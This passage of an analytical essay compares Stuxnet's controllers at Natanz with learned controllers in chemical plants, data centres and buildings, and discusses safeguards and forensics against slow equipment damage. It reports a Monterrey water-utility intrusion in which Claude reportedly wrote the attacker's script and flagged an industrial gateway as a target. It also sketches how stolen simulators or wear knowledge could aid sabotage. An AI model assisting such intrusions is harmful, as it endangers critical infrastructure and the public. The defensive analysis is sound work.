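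The article contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, which deleted itself before doing anything. It goes too far in attributing the whole difference between the two to knowledge of the machinery. Darktrace, the security company that analysed ZionSiphon, found that a logic error in the code that checked the malware's target had triggered the self-destruct routine, and that the part meant to change the plant's settings was unfinished. ZionSiphon's makers knew roughly what they wanted to do to a water plant but had not written working software, and AI models can now supply much of that software.

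Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help skilled attackers but not weaker ones. They reasoned that an attacker would still need industrial expertise, skill with obscure communication protocols and a way to steal data from the plant. That forecast was sensible in 2020, before general-purpose AI models could plan an intrusion or write the code for it.

According to Help Net Security, an attacker who broke into the network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, was looking for data to steal and did not know that the network led to industrial equipment. Anthropic's model Claude, which had also written the attacker's 17,000-line script, identified the industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attempt to get through the gateway failed because the utility's passwords were good enough, and investigators found no sign that the attacker ever saw the equipment behind it. Claude supplied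 the knowledge of what the gateway was, but the incident did not show whether it could also have supplied a way to damage a pump.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on trials by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested seven models on two simulated attacks, one of which had seven steps and targeted an industrial control system. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose as the models used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

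These results show that unfamiliar industrial networks are no longer much of an obstacle to a capable AI model, at least in a laboratory. But valves and motors move all day in normal use, and an intruder who can open a valve may still not know whether opening it will damage anything, or how long the damage will take to show. The most relevant study is Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, in which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than the work would otherwise have taken. The researchers were specialists with a good simulator, so the result fits the prediction that AI makes skilled people faster, but is weaker evidence about what a novice could do.

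A learned controller could make an attack even easier, because its owner has already collected much of what an intruder needs to know. Cary and Cebul describe researchers who modelled a water treatment testbed using only its stored operating data. They searched the model and found 27 ways to make a tank overflow. Tests showed that attacks found this way also worked on the testbed, which had no separate mechanical protection. An intruder who stole a controller's training simulator could skip the modelling and rehearse attacks on a model the owner had already checked against the plant.

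An overflowing tank is an easy target for such a search, since the model predicts the water level directly. Most training simulators do not model wear, so an attacker could use them to learn how to change the plant's state but not what wears it out. A controller's files can supply that information if its designers penalised wear. The heat-pump study's reward includes a penalty for each compressor start, and the pumped-storage study's index lists the movements most likely to age a pump. Owners need such terms to protect their machines, but anyone who obtains the files also gets some of the engineering knowledge that attackers usually lack.

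## How much authority learned controllers hold in working plants

An intruder who knows what wears out a machine can still do little with a controller that cannot move it. A learned controller's actuation authority depends on how many devices it can move, how far and how fast. It also depends on whether the controller can reach the protection system, whether a person reviews its commands, and whether several sites run the same policy, so that one change affects all of them. A learned controller that coordinates a whole process is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than the ones Stuxnet took over.

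### The two controllers at Natanz

The larger controller, a Siemens S7-417, ran the cascade protection system, and no separate protection system checked its commands. According to Langner, one S7-417 handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Each centrifuge had three isolation valves, so a single controller could shut nearly 3,000 valves.

The smaller of the two controllers Stuxnet targeted, a Siemens S7-315, set the speeds of the 164 motors in one cascade. These motors could run at up to 100,000 rpm, far above the rotors' normal 63,000, so the controller could set speeds high enough to destroy a rotor.

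Neither controller used much of this authority on an ordinary day, when few valves closed and rotor speeds stayed constant. An operator who saw the true commands during an attack would have found them very strange.

### Two valves on a distillation column

One of the longest-running learned controllers in a chemical plant moves two valves. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes it in a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the controller. ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its Yokkaichi plant in Japan. In 2022, operators at one purification tower still adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this tower because conventional control had not solved the problem, and it did not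 change the control loops that already worked well.

The two companies built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy in it. If engineers found the policy's behaviour hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, they trained it further. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The policy then moved the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over during that time, and all the product met its specification.

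ENEOS put rule-based limits on the policy and kept the plant's existing alarms and interlocks active. An interlock automatically blocks an action or stops equipment when conditions are unsafe. Operators could also switch the policy off and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the model "was never the only safety barrier".

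ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after a field test of almost a year in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS reported using 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. According to a footnote in the announcement, Yokogawa (2023), the comparison is with the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving does not apply to the whole plant. By 2026, the controller had been in use for more than four years, through regular maintenance shutdowns, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

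The policy has changed at least once in that time. The 2023 announcement stresses that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new, more stable version went into service in April 2022, also after a shutdown. Both statements could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if the old version would still have worked. Anyone investigating a worn valve would need to know which version was running when.

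A controller that operates two valves has little scope to cause sudden damage, especially with working interlocks, but it has more scope to cause wear. A valve that moves every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 movements a year, however narrow its limits. The companies' accounts do not include how often or how far the policy moves the valves. Operators also moved them often, so the policy may have reduced the wear.

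### From data centres to commercial chillers

Google had given a learned controller much broader authority four years earlier. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, which operators then carried out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions that broke the operators' constraints or that it rated low-confidence, and sent the best of the rest from the cloud to the data centre.

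The data centre's own control system then checked each action against a second set of limits before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, and the plant would return to its old rules, much as the Darmstadt plant does when its tank temperature goes out of range.

Energy savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao had deliberately confined the system to a narrower range than it could have used, which reduced the savings, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

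It is hard to tell from public sources how much authority Google's system has today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it as running across Google's global fleet, but supports this with the 40 per cent cut in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016, when people still carried out the system's recommendations. That figure is therefore not evidence of direct control. In *AI cooling optimization* (2026), Uptime Institute warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve.

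There is also some doubt about whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because the published evidence might describe a controller that only predicts and then picks the best option. A later team from Google and DeepMind called its own reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one in the data centres. Trained networks chose the actions either way, so the distinction matters little to the question of authority.

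Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method at two other sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They ran the learned controller and the conventional one on alternate days for three months at each site. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

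Unusually, the team published the full list of the 12 settings the controller could change at one of the sites. They included the water temperature at each of three chillers, which could range from 4 to 11 °C, and a flow of condenser water that could vary nearly eightfold. The controller could also set how many chillers, pumps and cooling towers ran. It chose new values every five minutes.

The reward counted only energy, not wear. Luo and colleagues relied instead on 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. One constraint stopped the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. The trained model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so it could not show whether one fewer chiller would be enough for two hours, and they gave that decision to hand-written rules. They also kept the controller from changing the order in which the chillers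 took turns, because the effects would take weeks to appear. The learned part therefore did not make the decisions that mattered most for chiller wear, but it still chose the number of pumps and cooling towers.

The constraints cut the possible combinations of actions at each step from about ten million to about 100,000. The building's own management system could alter an unsafe command before it reached the equipment. If the learned controller broke a limit by too much, the building returned to conventional control, and an operator had to flip a switch to turn the learned controller back on.

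The learned controller sometimes broke the limits on measurements, about as often as the conventional system did. The team also relaxed several limits after noticing that the conventional system took actions the learned one could not. This was reasonable because some limits were tighter than the building needed. But a controller's authority can grow this way, through a series of small edits to a configuration file, each with a sensible justification.

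The 2026 survey treats the work as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment.

### Broader deployments since 2025

Yokogawa has since used the ENEOS algorithm for a larger task. In October 2025, it announced that several coordinated learned controllers were running acid gas removal at Fadhili, an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses an amine to strip corrosive gases from natural gas. According to Yokogawa (2025), the companies introduced the controllers section by section, in three phases, until the controllers ran the core of the process. The team trained them in a simulator and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions.

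In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent, power use fell by around 5 per cent, and operators intervened much less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa did not disclose how many valves or pumps the controllers move, but the same algorithm went from controlling two valves to controlling the core of a process unit in under four years.

Oil refineries may be giving learned controllers more authority. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes controllers from the company Imubit that use reinforcement learning to optimise a process unit every few minutes, without waiting for an operator. PTQ's *Refining India March 2026 Issue* (2026) lists what a controller of this type would adjust in a crude oil distillation unit, including furnace heat, several flow rates and stripping steam. One benefit it describes is balancing yield and energy against the risk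 of corrosion, so at least some designers in this industry include slow damage in the controller's objective. These sources describe a product and an application, and do not establish how much authority any particular refinery has granted.

The newest systems in data centres respond faster. Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 account, now runs Phaidra, a company that sells learned controllers for cooling. Its controller monitors the power that racks of AI processors draw and changes the setpoints of the liquid-cooling units before the heat reaches the coolant. Phaidra (2026) reports that the controller responds in under 10 seconds, compared with three to five minutes for conventional control, and that temperature overshoots are 75 to 80 per cent smaller. The cloud company CoreWeave is extending the controllers across its liquid-cooled fleet. Phaidra also advertises autonomous control of cooling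 at Merck's largest manufacturing site.

Faster control is supposed to let operators run the coolant warmer, which saves energy but reduces their margin against sudden heat. If the controller failed or somebody altered it, a smaller rise in temperature would then be enough to overheat the processors. The processors would still slow themselves down if they overheated, because this protection does not depend on the cooling controller.

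### Language-model agents

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) describes AI as moving from supporting roles into the control loop. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial plants. He reports that some operators are exploring AI agents for mining and for battery, solar and wind farms, but he does not name the operators or say what the agents can control.

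The language-model tools that have been publicly described in more detail draft models or advise staff. *little m* (Li, 2026) presents an agent that turns written specifications and process diagrams into mathematical models for process control. The agent beat general-purpose AI models on 50 test scenarios, but the tests measured the quality of the mathematical models, not how a plant would run under them. In September 2026, the Texas company ControlRooms launched a set of agents that detect faults in chemical plants and help staff resolve them, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. AI models moved physical equipment within minutes in the Booz Allen laboratory trials, so the tools are probably limited to these roles more because plant owners are cautious than because the models lack the ability.

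An agent can have great influence over a plant without sending it live commands. In November 2026, Siemens announced an agent that checks existing control logic and builds new control modules for a system common in chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. The logic it writes may later run in the controllers that move valves, below the level at which supervisory limits apply. Stuxnet reached its targets from a similar position, through the engineering computers that load programs onto controllers. Langner calls these computers a prime target because they load those programs. The difference is that engineers can inspect the agent's logic before they load it, though the protection depends on how carefully they do it.

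### Is their authority wider?

The table compares the two controllers at Natanz with the best-described learned controllers. "Not published" means the owner or vendor left the detail out of its account.

| Controller | What it moves | Range and speed | Access to protection | Human review | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, pressure | Valves for up to 984 centrifuges | Fully open or shut, fast-acting | Ran the protection system itself | None for each command | One plant |
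| Natanz, speed | 164 motors | Stuxnet ordered 120 to 84,600 rpm | Could silence drive warnings, but did not run cascade protection | None for each command | One plant |
| ENEOS | Two valves | Within rule-based limits | None reported; alarms and interlocks stayed active | Every command for six months, then an off switch | One column |
| Google, 2018 | Data-centre cooling; number of settings not published | Every five minutes, in a narrowed range | None reported; local system checked each action | Operators could take over | Several data centres |
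| Luo and colleagues | 12 settings | Every five minutes; chillers could switch at most every two hours | None reported; building system could alter commands | Operator had to enable it | Two, each trained on its own data |
| Fadhili | Core of a gas-treatment unit; number of devices not published | Not published | Existing safety functions kept | Not published | One plant |
| Phaidra at CoreWeave | Setpoints of liquid-cooling units | Response in under 10 seconds | Not published | Not published | Extending across a fleet |

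On most of these measures, the documented cases contradict the claim that learned controllers have wider authority. ENEOS gave its policy control of two valves, while one controller at Natanz operated thousands. None of the accounts describes a learned controller that could disable a protection system. Where the owners have described their arrangements, the policy's commands pass through limits or checks that it cannot change, and operators can switch it off. Trade coverage suggests that the industry generally prefers this. In Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, the head of one software company describes semi-autonomous plants whose constraints keep people in a supervisory role.

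This narrower authority protects the plant only while an intruder stays at the supervisory level. An intruder who took over the PLC beneath a learned controller would have the PLC's full authority, as Stuxnet did.

The claim holds better for the variety of equipment under one controller. Each controller at Natanz controlled one type of device, and Langner found no coordination between the two attacks. The chiller controller set temperatures, flows and pump numbers together, and learned to make the cooling towers work harder so that the chillers could work less. A policy with the wrong objective could similarly shift load onto whichever machine its reward doesn't cover, while the building stayed comfortable and every setting remained in range.

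Constant adjustment also makes harmful commands harder to notice than they would have been at Natanz. A controller that picks 12 settings every five minutes makes nearly 3,500 choices a day, and no operator can review them all. Luo and colleagues' controller deliberately tried a promising action with an uncertain result about one time in 20, or some 14 times a day. They also retrained it daily on the latest data, so its behaviour one day did not reliably predict its behaviour the next.

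The controller's strange commands were sometimes correct. One chiller's sensor read about 1 °C higher than the main sensor that the team used to check the temperature limit. The controller learned to set that chiller to 8.3 °C when the limit was 7.2 °C, and the water came out at 7.2 °C. An operator who compared the setpoint with the limit would have wrongly concluded that the controller was violating it. After enough such harmless oddities, operators may stop investigating them, and an intruder would then have less need to falsify readings than Stuxnet's makers did.

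Learned controllers could most clearly exceed Natanz in the number of sites involved, though the evidence is thin. Luo and colleagues used one algorithm at both sites but trained it separately on each site's data, so a change to one policy would not have altered the other. Google and Phaidra do not specify whether their sites share a policy. The Chinese automation company SUPCON promotes a pre-trained model for closed-loop optimisation in industrial plants, according to ManufacturingTomorrow (2026). If many plants started from the same trained model, a fault in it could affect all of them, as could a mistake in a shared reward. Stuxnet, by contrast, had to infect each controller. Lee notes that attackers are already interested in fleets of small sites, describing a coordinated attack on distributed energy resources in Poland in December 2025.

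### What owners and vendors leave out

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell learned controllers or have bought them. They are good evidence that a controller ran and of how its owner says it was restrained, but poor evidence of how often such projects go wrong, because a company whose trial damaged a pump has little reason to present it at a vendor's conference. Some owners might not know that their controller caused damage. Lee argues that too many industrial organisations collect too little data to find the cause of an incident, and that autonomous decisions will make this harder. His company sells a remedy for this problem, but the Darmstadt results give his argument some independent support, since even researchers with full access to a plant could not fully explain why its engine runs differed so much from the simulation.

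A clean record at one site is also limited evidence of safety. A column that suffered a serious problem once every 16 months on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of running for four years without one. The ENEOS record therefore makes frequent failures unlikely, but it does not rule out a rate that would worry the owner of a hundred such columns.

The largest gap in the accounts is equipment wear. They report steam, power, product quality and temperature, which plants measure anyway. None reports how far valves travelled, how often pumps started or what repairs cost before and after the change. Sakura's statement that ENEOS had no problems related to the model is the closest to evidence about wear, since the plant has been through several years of maintenance. But if a valve wore out early and a technician replaced it at a scheduled shutdown, the company would probably record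 the replacement as routine maintenance, not as a problem with the model.

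## Safeguards against slow damage and ways to tell its causes apart

Plants that run learned controllers fit them with limits, alarms and off switches. Most of these safeguards respond to conditions at a single moment, so they may do little about gradual wear. The invented compressor is a useful test of them. It is rated for 100,000 starts, and a learned controller has raised its starts from 12 to 72 a day to follow electricity prices.

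### Limits on values, rates of change and run times

Fixed limits on temperature and current might never trip in the four years before the compressor wears out.

A limit on the rate of change restricts how far a setting can move in one step. It reduces thermal and mechanical shocks, so each start may do less damage, but the compressor can still start just as often.

Minimum times do restrict the number of starts. The table shows how much protection different rules would give this compressor:

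| Rule | Most starts a day | Shortest time to 100,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 minutes between starts | 96 | 2.9 years |
| At least 1 hour between starts | 24 | 11 years |
| At least 2 hours between starts | 12 | 23 years |
| At least 3 hours' running after each start | 8 | 34 years |

The 15-minute rule would not prevent any of the 72 daily starts. The longer rules do reduce starts, but they also block a quick restart on the rare day when the building needs one. They protect only the machines they cover, and Luo and colleagues' two-hour rule covered the chillers but not the pumps and cooling towers.

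### The hotel cooling system

*From Data to Valves* describes a controller with both a rate limit and a hold time. Every five minutes, a learned policy chooses how far to open the chilled-water valves that cool the air in a hotel, from 0 to 100 per cent. Fixed code then limits each valve's movement to 10 percentage points per cycle, measured from the last executed command, whatever its source. The code also holds each position for three cycles and ignores changes smaller than 2 points. Training cannot weaken these rules because they contain no learned parameters.

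Together, the rules allow about one move every 15 minutes. At that rate, a valve could make 96 moves a day and travel 960 points, or just under ten full strokes. Without the hold, it could travel three times as far. The hold therefore limits wear but does not prevent it. The rules also do not stop a valve from moving slowly to the wrong position. It could close completely in about two and a half hours.

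The designers also had to avoid rewarding the policy for keeping a valve closed while the rooms overheated, so they penalised energy use above a target and gave no reward for use below it. The comfort penalty, however, reached its maximum when a room was 2 °C from its target, so the reward did not discourage larger errors. In one set of simulations, the error exceeded 2 °C in 11 to 51 per cent of the policy's steps.

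Since 19 September 2026, the policy has run in shadow mode on 104 units in one hotel, which means the software logs its commands while the building's existing control system continues to move the valves. In the first results, the policy generally commanded more cooling in warmer rooms, as it should. But its commands for fan-coil units, which cool individual rooms, switched between extremes, and it had never trained on some units of this type. An engineer can see this switching in the log before it could wear out a valve.

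A newer version of the controller retrains every night on the hotel's records. When the team replayed sixty days of data, an early form of this version drifted 49 to 90 points from the existing control. The team now penalises the nightly policy when its actions differ from those of the approved policy.

The team acknowledges that none of this proves the policy improves comfort or saves energy. In shadow mode, the rooms respond to the old controller, so the log cannot show how they would have responded to the new one. A broken meter also left the team without energy data. The team next plans to run a live trial on alternate days.

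The team has not measured wear either. The reward penalizes moving a valve, but there is no evidence yet of whether the penalty is large enough. Counting the movements that the policy recommends in shadow mode would give a first estimate. If the software predicts few enough violations, it can promote a unit to active status after as little as five hours, which is far too short to learn anything about wear. Writing to the valves requires a separate approval.

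### Budgets for starts and fatigue

A budget limits the total over a longer period and leaves the timing to the controller. Suppose the compressor's owner allows 450 starts in a 30-day month. The old controller would use 360 of them, leaving 90 for unusual weather. The learned controller would use up the budget on the seventh day.

The owner must also decide what happens once the budget is used up. Blocking all further starts could leave the building without heating for more than three weeks, and an intruder could use up the budget early to cause this. Returning to the old controller would be safer, but it would make another 285 starts by the end of the month, for a total of 735. This is far below the 2,160 that the learned controller would have made, but well over the budget.

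To stay within 450, the learned controller has to hand over while the old one still has enough starts for the rest of the month. A separate device could check this continuously:

starts left ≥ 12 × days left

At 72 starts a day, the learned controller reaches the limit after a day and a half. By then it has used 108 starts, and the remaining 342 are exactly enough for 28.5 days at 12 a day.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to vehicles. Existing safety filters for automated driving mainly check for immediate dangers, such as collisions. The framework also checks whether a command would leave enough of a budget to complete the mission.

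When some cycles do more damage than others, the budget can use Miner's rule instead of a simple count. The shaft from the earlier example survives 10,000 heavy cycles or 100,000 light ones. If its owner allows it to use 1 per cent of its life each month, the monthly budget is 100 heavy cycles, 1,000 light ones or an equivalent mixture. Since the rule can be wrong by a factor of ten, the owner would still need to inspect the shaft.

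A budget also limits the damage a patient intruder can do. An intruder who knew the limit of 450 and stayed just below it would shorten the compressor's life from 23 years to about 18. But the budget works only if the intruder cannot reset the counter, so the counter should be separate from the controller. It should also detect the motor's actual starts, which the reward in the heat-pump trial might have missed.

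### A trusted controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex, high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, safe controller that can replace it. A monitor selects which one runs the plant. Engineers first used this architecture to test new controllers and update existing ones safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

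*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted Simplex for security in response to Stuxnet. Its Secure System Simplex Architecture puts the safe controller and the monitor on a separate chip between the main computer and the machine. Even an intruder with full control of the main computer has to send commands through this chip. The chip also times the main control program. Such programs usually take almost the same time on every run, so a change in timing may mean somebody has added code.

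The researchers tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only while a motor keeps moving the cart beneath it. A normal run of the control program took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the monitor accepted anything from 4.6 to 5.7. They imitated malware by adding arithmetic to the program. The monitor took at most 5.7 microseconds to detect timing changes of about 0.6 microseconds. They also tested ordinary Simplex, which monitors only the pendulum, by driving the motor at full voltage to topple the rod. Simplex took five control steps, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the attack.

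Timing would be less useful for detecting a tampered policy. A neural network of fixed size normally performs the same operations whatever its parameter values, so altering them would hardly change how long it takes to run. The monitor would have to rely on the state of the plant instead.

There, the monitor can recognise only the dangers its designers anticipated. Mohan and colleagues admit this limitation and give Stuxnet as an example. If nobody had programmed the monitor to check for harmful changes in motor speed, it would have let Stuxnet's commands through.

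Wear is also harder to handle than a falling pendulum, because the safe controller can bring a tilting rod upright again but cannot repair a crack. If the monitor waits until vibration crosses a limit, the machine may already be badly worn when the safe controller takes over. The monitor needs to act on how fast the machine is using up its life, which the budget check above allows.

Somebody still has to identify which actions use up the equipment's life. Sandia National Laboratories in the US has developed a tool for analyzing advanced reactor designs. *ARCADE Analysis Methods & Validation Pathway* describes how the tool simulates sequences of unsafe control actions to find those that cause physical harm. This kind of search can find slow damage only if the simulator includes wear.

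Interest in Simplex has grown because learned controllers are hard to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no amount of testing and verification before deployment can guarantee that a controller will meet only situations its designers anticipated. Simplex can also let the owner retrain the policy without repeating the whole safety argument, according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), provided the plant's safety depends only on the mechanism that checks commands. But the paper warns that one widely used method of certifying these checks does not meet the conditions for this. A start budget is a relatively simple case, because the counter works the same way whichever policy is running.

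### Independent sensors

All these safeguards can fail if they rely on false readings. Joe Weiss, a consultant on control-system security, argues in *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (Control, 2025) that monitoring the process sensors directly would have exposed the false data at Natanz, whereas monitoring the network would not. This is plausible for the pressure attack, in which the replayed readings differed greatly from the real pressure.

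In *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (2025), Blakely, Li and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the US tested whether software can find false readings among a plant's existing sensors. They used data from an experimental loop of molten sodium that reproduces conditions in the cooling system of an advanced reactor but has no nuclear core. They trained four detectors on 30 days of normal data covering 214 sensors and setpoints, then altered copies of other recordings to imitate attacks.

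The 12 scenarios included drifting sensors, oscillating flow readings, delayed feedback and valves that appeared to open and close at random. Each had five severity tiers, at 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the strongest version. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a moment during an attack as more suspicious than a normal moment. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

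| Detector | What it looks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | Sudden changes in a sensor's statistics | 0.785 |
| Forecasting network | Readings that differ from its predictions | 0.636 |
| Dependency analysis | Changed relationships between sensors | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | Readings that do not fit learned normal patterns | 0.580 |

Attacks coordinated across several simulated sites were the easiest to detect, with an average score of 0.739. Attacks that rounded the readings to fewer decimal places and added noise were the hardest, at 0.592. Change-point detection relies on small natural fluctuations, which the rounding removed, so it sometimes rated normal data as more suspicious than falsified data.

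Stronger attacks were not reliably easier to detect. The correlation between severity and score never rose above 0.25, and two kinds of attack tended to become harder to detect as they grew stronger. Blakely and colleagues think their severity tiers may have been too similar. They also did little to tune the detectors, so better results should be possible.

The scores are too low for operators to rely on the alarm alone. The detectors worked with one reading every 30 seconds, so a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent would produce 29 false alarms a day. The exact figures also need some caution, because a later paper by the same team, *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025), gives identical average scores but reports 15 scenarios and 300 experiments instead of 12 and 243.

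The team also tried a physics-based method called PRO-AID, which checks whether readings obey the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. It can estimate quantities that no sensor measures, such as the flow in one branch of a pipe, from the readings around it. In one demonstration, the researchers raised a thermocouple's reading by 5 °C. The temperatures around a heat exchanger became inconsistent, and a heater stayed on even though the false reading was above the heater's 250 °C setpoint. When they made two thermocouples drift together, the heat-exchanger check barely changed, but the heater's behaviour still revealed the attack.

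This second clue might disappear in a real attack. The researchers altered only copies of the data, so the heater kept responding to the true temperature. If an intruder had sent the false reading to the heater's controller, the heater would have switched off as expected. The conservation equations could still have revealed a problem, but the team reported no detection scores for them.

Neither approach would necessarily flag the overworked compressor, because its readings are all accurate. A vibration or motor-current sensor could still help by providing an independent count of the compressor's starts.

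### Human review and the 2025 guidance

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends that, where AI updates control logic, owners use safety thresholds, alternative sensor output or changes of state to trigger human involvement.

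CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses. They also recommend that owners set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, make sure the plant can fall back to conventional automation or manual operation, and log the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.

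The guidance does not address cumulative damage, such as fatigue or wear from frequent switching, although it quotes a definition of safety that includes damage to equipment. It comes closest in an invented example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, where the listed risk is that a wrong prediction could lead the owner to replace equipment too early. An owner could follow all the advice, set thresholds only for temperature and current, and still wear out the compressor in four years.

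Human review can fail in the same way if people see only one command at a time. Each of the compressor's 72 daily starts might look sensible because electricity is cheap and the building needs heat. An operator who compared weekly totals would notice that the compressor had started 504 times instead of 84. The six-month review at ENEOS could have revealed extra valve wear only if operators also tracked how often and how far the valves moved.

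### Why damage passes for malfunction

If nobody counted the starts and the compressor failed after four years instead of 23, a mechanic would probably record an early equipment failure and order a replacement. Weiss (2025), in *What have we learned since Stuxnet*, argues that attackers can exploit this habit by making sabotage look like a malfunction. He adds that sensors, actuators and drives lack the forensic records investigators would need to identify a cyberattack.

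*Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents* (Weiss, Eilts and Lynn, 2026) argues that a company starts its cyber-incident response only after somebody has identified the problem as a cyber incident. Darrell Eilts, chief information officer of the New Orleans water utility, observes that operations staff can recognise unusual equipment behaviour but are not trained to suspect a cyber cause. Security staff are trained to suspect one but may not recognise the unusual behaviour. Managers may also prefer to call an incident an equipment failure, because a cyber incident can bring reporting duties, bad publicity and a delayed restart.

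PRO-AID's classification scheme classifies a slow decline in performance with physically consistent readings as component wear and recommends maintenance. That would be correct for the compressor, but it would not explain why the compressor wore so fast.

Weiss says that his private database contains nearly 20 million control-system incidents, but outsiders cannot check it, and he counts unintentional faults as cyber incidents. His argument about misdiagnosis does not depend on the total. He points out that people also make the opposite mistake of taking an accident for an attack. A 2021 incident at the water system in Oldsmar, Florida, was widely reported as a cyberattack but was an operator's error.

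His broad definition is useful here because, if the company treats unexplained damage to equipment run by a learned controller as a possible cyber incident, staff will save the logs and policy files before anyone knows whether the cause was malicious.

### How to separate the causes

An investigator could begin by counting the compressor's starts. In the four years before it failed, it would have made about 17,000 starts at the old rate or 100,000 at the new one. A count near 17,000 would suggest a defective part, poor maintenance or an unrealistic rated life, although the investigator would also need to check whether the starts were unusually harsh. A count near 100,000 would explain the wear, but the investigator would still need to find out who or what caused the extra starts.

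The count of starts should come from an instrument the controller cannot alter, such as a separate counter or power meter. If it shows 72 starts a day while the plant's log shows 12, somebody may have falsified the log, though a logging fault could have the same effect. Status labels can also be wrong. Tests of the hotel system found that 78 of the 104 units reported the policy as active when it was sending no commands.

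The investigator next traces the commands. If the PLC started the compressor without a command from the policy, the problem is in a control layer below the policy. If the policy did command the starts, the investigator can rerun an approved copy of the policy on the logged observations and compare its commands with those in the log.

To rerun the policy, an investigator needs the exact version in use at the time, which may be hard to find if the owner retrains the policy every night. The investigator also needs any internal memory the policy had, since the hotel policy, for example, uses the previous 20 steps. If the policy makes some choices at random, the investigator needs the original random numbers or has to compare the overall pattern of commands.

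If the approved copy orders only 12 starts a day, the controller was probably running a different policy, possibly because of tampering or an unrecorded update. If the copy orders 72, the investigator should compare the logged observations with independent measurements, because an intact policy may have been responding to false readings.

If the observations are accurate too, the investigator can check the reward next. The price per start may have been well below the true cost, as in the earlier example. To test this, the investigator could retrain the policy with the true cost, preferably several times because training results vary. If the new policies settle near 12 starts a day, the low price explains the damage.

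The table shows what these checks would be likely to find:

| Check | Ordinary wear or a defective part | Badly chosen reward | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent start count | Near the expected number | Far above it | Often far above it |
| Plant log compared with the counter | They agree | They agree | They may disagree |
| Approved policy rerun on logged observations | Gives the same commands | Gives the same commands | Gives different commands if an intruder replaced the policy |
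| Observations compared with independent sensors | They agree | They agree | They disagree if an intruder falsified readings |
| Reward, simulator and training data compared with the approved versions | They match | They match | They differ if an intruder changed them after approval |

These checks cannot distinguish an intruder who changed the reward before approval from a designer who made a mistake. The investigator would need records of who changed the reward, when and why, and would have to ask the designers what reward they had intended. A corrupted simulator would be similarly hard to identify without a clean copy.

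Much of this evidence may be gone by the time the compressor fails. If the plant keeps logs for one year, they will cover only about the last quarter of the compressor's life. They could still show that it was starting 72 times a day, but not when the rate first rose or which version of the policy raised it. Saving each version of the policy and its reward, with a daily total from the independent counter, would preserve that history and take little storage.
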